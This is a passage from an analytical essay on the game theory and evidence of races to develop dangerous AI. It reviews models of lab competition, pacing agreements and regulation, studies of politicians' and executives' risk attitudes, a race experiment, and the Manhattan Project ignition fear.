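Polborn, one of the three authors, had earlier reached almost the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, players choose how tightly to restrict their own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger in the contest that follows, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. A single developer would stay at a safe level, two rivals are the worst case, and each further rival makes the safest equilibrium a little safer.

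If the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and risk rises in proportion to how loose the players' restrictions are, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 6.7 percent with two players and 4.5 percent with five. A player that loosens its restrictions slightly may well overtake one rival, but is less likely to overtake four. The loss it faces from a catastrophe hardly changes, because that loss is its own death, however many others die.

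The risk here depends more on how much strength affects who wins than on the number of players. If the outcome is ten times as responsive to strength, the risk is 42 percent with two players and 32 percent with five, even though victory is still worth only a tenth of the loss. These figures assume that the players settle on the safest equilibrium. Another equilibrium always exists in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because one player's restraint cannot lower a risk that the others have already created.

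### Money and the critical market size

Extra money can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are in it. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, as in Tan's "suicide region".

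If every firm gets more resources, AGI arrives sooner both below and above the critical size. The extra resources also make AGI less dangerous below that size and more dangerous above it, probably because they shorten the wait. When AGI is worth having, firms lose by waiting, and they skimp on safety partly to get it sooner. With more resources, the wait is short anyway and they can take more care. When AGI is expected to do more harm than good, firms benefit from waiting, so each has some reason to go slowly and put off the danger. That reason weakens if well-funded rivals are about to bring on the danger regardless, so firms put more of their resources into speed.

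A government that restricted computer chips to slow a race between two or three firms could therefore make the result less safe. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and speed. This is hard to apply to the AI industry because the critical size depends on the probability and severity of a catastrophe, and people who disagree about those will disagree about whether the industry is above or below it.

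### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

An AI developer can hurry because it wants the prize or because it ignores the danger to others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these reasons in a model of three AI laboratories. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. The race takes place during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, delay reduces the danger because safety knowledge builds up over time.

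In that scenario, the labs spend half their computing power on capability research, complete the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

The labs race faster than this because arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and because each lab ignores what its haste could cost the other two, which is an externality. Gan removes the two forces in turn:

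| Forces acting on the labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prize and externality | 50% | 75% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Prize only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the prize before the externality lowers the risk to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the possible reduction. Removing it after the externality contributes only 39 percent of the reduction, so the prize's average share is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the damage it could do gives every advantage of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that damage. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 percent risk, the prize's average share falls to 44 percent.

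The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The exercise therefore calculates how strongly the prize would have to attract labs for them to race at that speed. It is not evidence that real labs race because of the prize. The common rule also considers only the labs' interests, not those of customers and bystanders, so a rule that counted everyone's lives would presumably set an even slower pace.

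In the model, a larger prize increases the risk from racing. The risk is 49 percent when the prize makes up a quarter of what the labs stand to gain, 75 percent when it makes up half, and 81 percent when it makes up three quarters. Adding labs also increases the risk, from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

This conflicts with Polborn, who found two rivals to be the worst case, because the two models add up danger differently. In Gan's main version, each lab is responsible for a smaller share of the total danger as more labs join, so it has less reason to be careful. When Gan instead gives every lab a fixed amount of danger, the incentive to win the prize is strongest with three labs and weakens after that, roughly as in Polborn's model. The total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case tested, because there are more labs whose systems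 could fail. In Polborn's model, five equally unrestrained systems are no more dangerous than one, because there is a single unknown limit and they all stay under it or all cross it. Extra rivals are therefore more worrying if each system could fail for its own reasons than if all the systems share one flaw.

### When rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research and keeps to it, so none can respond if another speeds up. If a single lab cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Gan concludes that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to go slower.

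Competitors have more options when they can observe and respond to one another. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development until safety research catches up, and Altman and Musk supported him. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

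In this model, two firms can change speed at any moment, up to a maximum of 1. Safety advances at a steady rate g, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability rises. The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace themselves by moving together at rate g.

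If disaster occurs at a constant rate λ beyond the safe level, pacing is an equilibrium when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is one when λ is at most (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, both are, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, permanent racing breaks down because a leading firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival doesn't. As in the stag hunt, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain.

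Fiercer rivalry can also make it easier for firms to slow down together. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, so that each firm's progress hurts the other more, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Two firms that mostly take profits from each other gain little by advancing side by side, so they lose little by slowing down together. But if the firms have already left safety too far behind, the leader would rather keep its lead and accept the danger than wait for safety to catch up.

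Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can develop a model in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore survives only if rivals find out quickly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model in which firms decide when to stop, finds that poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition, where each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first.

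Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so a team can use news of a rival only to work out whether a gamble is worthwhile. In later models, firms meet repeatedly and can use the same news to respond to a rival's restraint with their own. These models are a better guide to AI companies, which release new systems every few months and can change their plans between releases. The older model may still describe the end of a race, when there is no time left to respond.

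### When regulation does harm

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) describe cases where rules requiring more caution do harm, even if competition sometimes makes developers too reckless. In their model, developers race toward a large prize and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

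Suppose the prize is close. If all developers are unsafe, they finish s times as fast as if all were safe, but they lose their gains with probability p. They do better than if all were safe when s(1 − p) is above 1, which means a risk below 33 percent if s is 1.5. But unsafe conduct spreads through the population whenever the risk is below 78 percent, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Rules that enforce safety therefore leave developers better off when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the rules slow down work that would have been worth the risk, and above 78 percent, developers are careful without them.

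When the prize is distant, developers can be too cautious. They depend mainly on the income they earn before reaching it, and safe conduct tends to prevail, in some cases even when the risk is low enough that everyone would gain from moving faster. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in those cases.

These results fit ordinary technologies better than catastrophic ones. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the developers' average gain. The limits stay the same when they test a version in which the racers share the setback, but neither version includes harm to people outside the race. If a setback also did outsiders nine times as much harm as the prize is worth, the same accounting would lower the risk below which rules do harm from 33 percent to about 3 percent. A 30 percent chance of losing the investment may be acceptable for a new industrial robot,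 but hardly anyone would accept a 30 percent chance of losing the world's population.

### Customers, courts and monopolies

Competition can also make products safer, because customers can switch suppliers when a product fails. A company whose product injures people may have to pay damages and may also lose its reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from quality. For example, an AI assistant that deletes a client's files is both unsafe and a bad product.

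This pressure depends on accidents that are common enough for customers to notice and small enough for the company to survive. After a shared catastrophe there may be no customers left to switch and no court to award damages, and even a smaller disaster could cost far more than the company responsible owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the leading companies neglect research on rare catastrophic failures, and it cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. More safety work may also encourage more speed. In Gan's model, when every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs race harder, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same share devoted to safety, the risk would be 4 percent.

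The models of Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. both suggest that mergers could reduce the danger. A single developer would have no rival to outrun. But there would also be no rival to expose its mistakes or offer the public an alternative, and its owner could still be reckless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports a warning that a company with a decisive lead in AI could turn its economic power into political control. If companies expected mergers to leave only one of them, the prize for being that company would grow, and a larger prize is the change that most reliably makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics think government action to slow AI would mainly protect the profits of the leading firms.

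Rivals could instead agree on a pace and keep competing on everything else. Gan distinguishes agreements about the pace of research, which could make everyone safer, from agreements about prices or output, which competition law exists to prevent. But companies that meet to discuss pace can easily discuss prices or output too. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan reports that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, although the accord sets no limit on speed.

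Gan's other remedy is for every lab to publish its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead of the others, and each would share in all the danger its research created, so in the model the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without a merger or an agreement. Real labs publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the reason to race. Publication would also give the discoveries to foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

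## Are leaders of firms and states more willing to take risks than other people?

In most of the models so far, every competitor has the same attitude to risk, so the danger comes from competition itself. But real leaders had to win their positions, and those contests may have favored people who take risks. If so, some of the danger comes from the kind of person who becomes a leader, and it would remain even if rival leaders trusted one another completely.

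### What it takes to win a crowded contest

Suppose 100 people compete for a single position, which goes to whoever gets the highest score. Fifty play safe and score 1 for certain. The other fifty gamble, and each scores 3 with a probability of 10 percent and 0 otherwise. The gamblers average only 0.3, but a safe player can win only if all fifty gambles fail. The chance of that is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent, so a gambler wins about 99.5 percent of the time. About 45 of the gamblers will score 0, but people who look only at the winner will almost always see a gambler who succeeded.

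Gamblers are favored to win only when there are many competitors. One gambler against one safe player wins 10 percent of the time. With five of each, one of the gamblers wins 41 percent of the time, and that chance exceeds 50 percent only when there are at least seven of each.

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, modelled such contests repeated over many generations. They wanted to know whether competition for mates could have made men more willing than women to take risks. In their main model, a very large population splits at random into groups of equal size. Only the highest scorer in each group reproduces, leaving enough offspring to replace the whole group, and the offspring all choose the same gamble as their parent. They found that risk-takers take over in large groups, as economists had long conjectured, but not necessarily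 in small ones.

In a group of two, a gamble spreads if it usually beats the alternative, regardless of how risky it is. Dekel and Scotchmer compare a certain score of 1 with two gambles that also average 1. The first gamble scores 1.5 two times in three and otherwise 0, so it usually beats the certain score and takes over. The second scores 2.5 one time in three and otherwise 0.25, so it usually loses and dies out. In a large group, somebody is bound to do very well, so only the highest possible scores matter. The population ends up choosing the gamble with the best chance of those scores, even if it usually turns out badly.

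Their method also shows how the outcome in the first example depends on group size. In groups of fewer than ten, safe players win more than their share whatever the mix of the two types, so they take over. In groups of 35 or more, gamblers always win more than their share. In groups of 10 to 34, the two types coexist, because gamblers do well when they are rare and badly when they are common.

Selection for risk is weaker if the whole population competes in one huge contest. When two gambles have the same best score, somebody nearly always reaches it, so it makes no difference which gamble is worse the rest of the time. Gamblers still take over if they can reach scores that nobody else can, as in the first example.

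Nobody inherits a chief executive's taste for risk, so this is only an analogy for how leaders emerge. But a single contest can still select for risk-takers, and the importance of group size suggests that they are more common among the winners of large contests. The founder of a leading technology company has outdone a very large number of other founders. A party leader or an executive promoted from within has usually beaten only a few rivals at a time, and may have done so more through caution than through taking risks.

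The larger gap in the argument is that these contests select people who are willing to risk their own prospects. A contender who scored 0 lost a job, and nobody else was worse off. Someone who risked his savings on a company might still refuse to put his neighbors' lives at risk for it.

The winners may not like risk, since only first place counts and gambling is therefore the best strategy for everyone who wants the position. In the crowd of 100, each gambler has about a 2 percent chance of winning and each safe player about a 0.01 percent chance, so even a very cautious person would prefer to gamble. Other contenders may gamble because they are too optimistic. Someone who wrongly believed that the gamble paid off half the time would expect an average score of 1.5 and would gamble for that average alone. Researchers have to measure attitudes to risk directly, because they can't tell from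 a leader's record of long shots whether the cause was temperament, optimism or the rules of the contest.

### Legislators and their voters

*Are political representatives more risk-loving than the electorate?* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2018) reports on a questionnaire sent in 2012 to the 620 members of the German federal parliament and the 512 members of four state parliaments, of whom 298 replied. The politicians rated their general willingness to take risks at 6.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents to a large national survey, answering the same question, averaged 4.8.

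Politicians are more likely than voters to be male and well educated, and both traits are associated with greater willingness to take risks. Heß and colleagues therefore matched each politician with a citizen of the same sex and education and nearly the same age. The politicians were still more willing to take risks in every area the researchers compared, including driving, health and money. The gap also remained when the researchers compared politicians only with citizens who had a strong interest in politics. According to DIW Berlin's *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population*, the federal legislators were more willing to take risks than even the self-employed.

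Respondents to the questionnaire also imagined winning 100,000 euros in a lottery. They could invest some or all of it, with an even chance of doubling their investment or losing half of it. Under the utility formula from the first section, a person with no other money would invest about 50,000 euros if θ is 1 and about 24,000 if θ is 2. The politicians generally chose to invest more than the public.

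Only about a quarter of the legislators replied, and some may have had their staff fill in the form. The matching also ignored wealth, which makes risk easier to bear. Still, a gap of 1.6 points is large for this kind of scale, and it appeared however the researchers asked the question. They think politics attracts people who like risk, since attitudes to risk form early in life and a political career takes years of effort with no guarantee of office.

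The gap was widest for career risks and for trusting other people. The argument from contests predicts a wide gap on careers, but that gap has little bearing on nuclear war. The politicians also rated themselves as bold in political decisions, but the national survey had no comparable question. Heß and colleagues find the gap fairly reassuring because they think a democracy benefits from politicians who will take necessary risks, while parliaments and courts keep them in check. This is less reassuring where one person can decide quickly, as with the launch of nuclear weapons.

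### Gambling with other people's lives

An experiment with politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel comes closer to the question. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave members of parliament a well-known problem about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One program would save exactly 200. The other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Half the participants read about the number of people each program would save. The rest read about the number who would die, although the programs were the same. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives the share who chose the gamble among 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens:

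| Wording | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| People saved | 41% | 36% |
| People who die | 80% | 71% |
| Average of the two | 63% | 54% |

The politicians gambled more often, by 9 percentage points on average. With so few politicians, the estimate of 63 percent could be off by about 9 points either way, so the true gap might be close to zero. Changing the wording of the problem shifted the politicians' choices by 39 points and the citizens' by 35, about four times the gap between the two groups. Sheffer and Loewen found in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* that the wording also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States.

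Politicians and citizens differed more clearly on a question about a loan program for small businesses. In the question, a government had put 500 million dollars into the program five years earlier and lost part of it. Officials now wanted another 100 million, which they expected to recover along with the missing money. Among politicians, 84 percent voted to continue, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are more inclined to persist with a failing project. If so, they might also be slow to abandon a dangerous weapon or AI program after spending heavily on it.

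But the politicians may have trusted the officials' forecast more than the citizens did. Support among politicians was slightly lower when the program had lost 200 million dollars than when it had lost 50 million. If past losses were driving the decision, the larger loss should have made them more determined to continue.

German legislators also seem cautious when other people bear the consequences. In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria* (Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues, 2023), legislators chose for groups whose members wanted different things, and they cared much more about sparing people their least-favored option than about giving them their favorite. The University of Mannheim's *How politicians really decide* reports that 423 legislators and more than 1,000 citizens took part, and that the two groups had similar values. The experiment did not involve small chances of disaster, so it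 is indirect evidence. Even so, the result contrasts with the other study, in which members of the same parliaments described themselves as bold.

The small gap in the disease problem is also consistent with a 2022 review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found that researchers often overstate the differences between elites and the public.

### Chief executives and the cushion of wealth

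The gap appears wider among business leaders. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013), in *Managerial attitudes and corporate actions*, gave personality tests to senior executives and found chief executives significantly more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than the general population. These traits were related to their companies' financial policies, so they may well affect how the companies behave. According to an anonymous blog post, *CEOs and decision making under risk & uncertainty* (2022), the study found that only 9.8 percent of chief executives were risk averse, compared with 64 percent of people of a similar age. The blog is a weak source for such a striking figure, and the executives presumably had much more money to fall back on.

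Optimism and tolerance of risk are hard to separate, because a person who expects to win a bet has less reason to fear it. The Fuqua School of Business's *Study: CEOs Are More Optimistic, More Open To Risk* reports that 80 percent of American chief executives were "very optimistic", compared with 65 percent of chief financial officers. Chief financial officers are also wealthy and successful, so money and rank are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

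These tests were not designed for the heads of AI companies, so they can't confirm Growiec and Prettner's suspicion that those leaders are less risk-averse than most people (a lower θ in their model).

Wealth may make people more willing to take risks. The Santa Fe Institute's *Personal risk tolerance has sweeping implications for how societies evolve* (2025) describes a model of how this could happen, which Alejandro Pérez Velilla, Paul Smaldino and colleagues published in *Psychological Review* in 2025. In the model, families protect children from the consequences of taking risks. Adults face those consequences themselves, and they learn from their own experience and from other people. Those with a "wealth buffer" can absorb losses, so they experiment and discover which risks are worth taking. Those without one learn to be cautious, and they pass this caution on to later generations even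 when conditions improve.

Smaldino illustrates the idea with a story from a biography of Elon Musk, who once bet all his chips on every hand of a poker game. This is a bad strategy for anyone who can't buy more chips. If every hand is an even bet, a player with one stack of chips has a 50 percent chance of going out on the first hand. A player who can afford ten stacks has about a one in a thousand chance of losing ten hands in a row.

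The model is a theory of how people learn and is not based on measurements of any leader's attitude to risk. If it is right, a wealthy founder may have learned habits that could be dangerous when everybody's lives are at stake, because nobody can try again after a catastrophe that kills them. A founder who thought carefully about extinction might instead be more cautious, since standard economic models predict that wealth alone makes people more careful about that risk.

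### When the boldest competitor decides for everyone

All these studies compare averages, but in a race the most extreme competitor may matter more. The example in the first section had five people who would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 0, 0, 1, 4 and 45 percent. Suppose each ran a laboratory that could build a dangerous technology on its own, and building it carried a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Four would refuse and the fifth would go ahead. The outcome would be reckless even though the five leaders were, on average, no more willing to take risks than the public.

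In Polborn's model from the previous section, where the loosest restrictions set the danger for everyone, such a person also changes what everyone else does. A player with stricter restrictions than a rival faces the same danger but has a smaller chance of winning, so it does better to loosen its restrictions to match. All the players end up with equally loose restrictions, and how loose depends only on the player who values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe.

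Suppose there are five players and the other settings are the same as in the earlier figures. If all five think a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as victory would be good, they run a risk of about 0.5 percent. If one of them thinks it would be only ten times as bad, the risk is 4.5 percent. If one thinks it would be only as bad as victory would be good, the risk is 29 percent, and the caution of the other four makes no difference.

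The result depends on the assumption that restraint is useless unless everyone practices it. If each system could fail independently, a careful player would reduce the total danger by staying strict, and might choose to. Polborn also considers a version in which a stronger technology costs money to develop. In that version, players who care much less about winning than the boldest player may hold back.

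Polborn's historical example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project to build the atomic bomb. When Compton first heard that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the ocean or the atmosphere, he thought accepting Nazi rule was better than taking any chance of ending humanity. Later he was willing to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million. If the bomb raised the chance of winning the war by 30 percentage points, for example, this threshold implies that he considered the end of humanity about 100,000 times as bad as victory would be good. In Polborn's model, five players like him would run a risk of about five in a million. Replacing one of them with the boldest player from the earlier example would raise the risk to 29 percent, the same as in that example.

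Calculations put the danger slightly below Compton's limit, and the project continued. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the odds so precisely, because the physicists might have been using the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged the effect of one ingredient. Even an extremely cautious leader can take a far larger risk than he intends if his estimate of the danger is wrong.

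Mistakes like this become more likely to cause harm as more people are able to act, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several laboratories all want what is best for the world, and are each deciding whether to release a technology that would in fact do more harm than good. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be beneficial, the chance of a release is 10 percent with one laboratory, 41 percent with five, and 88 percent with twenty. The laboratory with the most optimistic estimate acts first, and the others can't undo the release.

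Nobody in this example is greedy or unusually fond of risk, and nobody gains by beating the others, so the remedy differs from the remedy for a race. If the five laboratories agreed to release the technology only when a majority judged it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41 percent to about 0.9 percent. The vote helps less if they all rely on the same data or the same flawed theory, because they would tend to make the same mistake. It also fails if one laboratory refuses to accept the result, perhaps because it is more confident than the rest.

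The curse could also start a race. One overconfident laboratory might release its system by mistake, and more careful competitors might then loosen their restrictions to keep up, as in Polborn's model.

### Developers who do not fear the danger

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, believes that many AI developers are going fast because they want to. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025, he rejected the idea that everyone in the industry would prefer to slow down but feels forced to keep up. He thinks too many developers don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care about them. He expects that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He thinks progress would slow only a little if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies.

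Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, and he told Wiblin that he was "not exactly a neutral party". His argument helps to defend the company, which critics accuse of making the race worse. He may still be right, and he knows the industry well, but he was giving his own impressions, not survey evidence of what developers believe.

His prediction about Anthropic's departure doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't show whether the other developers would stop if everyone else did. In a stag hunt, one hunter's departure doesn't make the rest trust one another. Developers who would join a general halt might still be pleased to lose one competitor. Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call to pace the frontier in September 2026, which suggests that at least some leaders would consider a general halt, though it is easy to support a slowdown before anyone has to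 slow down.

In one of Karnofsky's two descriptions of these developers, they would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business of all time. To accept that bet, a person must think success would be at least as good as catastrophe would be bad, like the player who raised the risk to 29 percent in the example above. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse such a bet, however large the prize. In Karnofsky's other description, the developers merely doubt the danger, so they might stop if new evidence appeared.

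Business leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is. Polborn cites a 2023 survey at a Yale summit in which 42 percent of the chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. But disbelief can't easily explain why leaders take the risk when they give high odds of disaster themselves. According to If Anyone Builds It, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

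The essay accepts that an engineer might reason that the world is in danger whether or not he takes a well-paid job at an AI company. But it treats explanations of this kind as somewhat overdone and gives examples of people who harmed themselves by believing that something dangerous was safe. Thomas Midgley, an engineer who insisted that his lead products were harmless, gave himself lead poisoning. A leader's wish to stay alive therefore gives only limited protection against a shared catastrophe, because the leader may misjudge the danger.

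Whole professions can misjudge risk in the same way. For more than two decades from the 1950s, anesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients. In the 1980s, anesthesiologists adopted simple monitoring standards and cut the death rate by a factor of about 100. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they had tolerated the earlier deaths because surgery killed more people. They were not racing anyone, and they had little to gain from the deaths.

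These examples show that such mistakes happen, but not how often, because an essay about inventors who hurt themselves will leave out the many who judged the danger correctly. The essay's claim that founders are selected for optimism is more useful here. In 2015, some people already thought that a superintelligence might be very hard to control, and none of them founded OpenAI. Competition among the many optimists would then tend to favor those who made the largest bets. Together, these two selection effects could put unusually confident people in charge of AI, even though no one chose them for their willingness to endanger others.

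## Does rivalry make people take greater risks in practice?

People in a competitive field may act recklessly for reasons other than rivalry, so the best evidence would come from watching the same people make similar choices with and without a rival. Nobody can run that test with a real catastrophe, so researchers have studied contests for money instead. There are also a few historical cases in which a rival's position changed while a dangerous project was under way.

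### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play the heads of two competing technology companies. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

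Players also earned a little in each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 units more than Safe, whatever the rival did. But it also raised the chance that, if she won, she would suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the race. Losers faced no setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on her group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

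These rules make it very tempting to be slightly less careful than the other player. In a nine-round race in the 90 percent group, two players who always choose Safe each end with 59 units. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, she wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 units, after allowing for a 10 percent chance of losing everything. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 6.8 units.

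Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected fewer unsafe choices in the 90 percent group than in the 60 percent group, and expected players' attitudes to risk to predict their choices. They measured those attitudes before the race by offering players six gambles, from a sure 28 units to a coin toss that paid either 2 or 70. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group, and those who had picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

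The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. This suggests people respond to a large enough difference in danger. But 69 percent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the difference in choices is no longer statistically significant once a regression accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

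The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. In one regression, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after her rival made a safe move would have about a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one. Some of this effect may come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start, rather than from one player copying the other. When Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for each pair's general level of recklessness, the effect was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance.

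The title of their paper emphasizes a different result, that players took more risks when they were behind, but the evidence for it is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. If position made no difference, a result at least that strong would turn up 4.8 percent of the time. The evidence was weaker still in a similar regression that left out players' first moves. After a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe than those who were behind. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance.

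Even if trailing players did take more risks, the reason could be the game's rules rather than a fear of falling behind. A player with no hope of winning didn't need to worry about a setback, so choosing Unsafe earned her an extra 1.4 units a round. A leader could better protect her prize by choosing Safe.

The experiment also leaves two larger gaps. First, every participant had a rival, so it doesn't show how the same people would have behaved alone. Second, each player's recklessness could put only her own money at risk, whereas in a shared catastrophe each would have suffered from the other's choices. That might have made players more considerate, or, as Tan's model predicts, it might have made them abandon caution once they expected the other to be reckless. A version with some solo players and a setback that hit both companies would be a much better test of the claim about elites.

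### Fund managers who fall behind

Professional investors face a similar temptation with more money at stake. Savers put a lot of money into the year's best-performing funds but are slower to leave the worst ones, and managers earn fees on the amount they manage. A manager who is behind in June can therefore gain a lot if a gamble succeeds and may lose little if it fails. Because the manager is gambling with other people's savings, this is a closer parallel to a catastrophic risk than the £2 race.

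Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, compared 334 American growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that trailed at midyear tended to increase the volatility of their returns over the rest of the year more than funds that led. The effect became stronger as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance.

Later researchers found the pattern less reliable. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily returns instead of monthly ones and found no sign that trailing funds took more risk. He argued that links between one day's returns and the next had distorted the monthly estimates. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, found that trailing managers increased their risk to catch up when they had little reason to fear for their jobs, but reduced it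 when dismissal was a serious threat, which might explain why the effect is inconsistent.

Competitive weightlifting gives a clearer measure of risk, because lifters announce the weight they will attempt. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that competitors just behind the leaders took the most risk. Those further down the ranking were more cautious, presumably because a risky lift would not have won them anything.

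Rivalry therefore seems to encourage gambles, but mainly among people close enough to win who don't expect to suffer much if they fail. An AI company in second place may meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the kind of failure. Limited liability protects its owners from the full cost of an ordinary disaster, but they could still die in a shared catastrophe. We can't tell from the funds and weightlifters how much difference that makes.

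### The fear of burning the atmosphere

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had a rival and believed, for a while, that their work might kill everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to warn Arthur Compton. The two men concluded that they needed more experiments, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

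Compton's first reaction, as the previous section described, was to refuse any such risk, yet he did not stop the project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he and Oppenheimer feared a German bomb so much that they saw no option but to press ahead while they tried to work out the odds. This did not quite contradict his first reaction, because only an explosion could set fire to the air. He could keep racing Germany for three years before he had to decide whether to take the risk.

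Compton's later limit of three in a million is weak evidence of the risk he was prepared to take in 1945. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, and either of them may have settled on the number years after the test. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. When another physicist repeated the figure in 1975, Hans Bethe, who made the first calculations, replied that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

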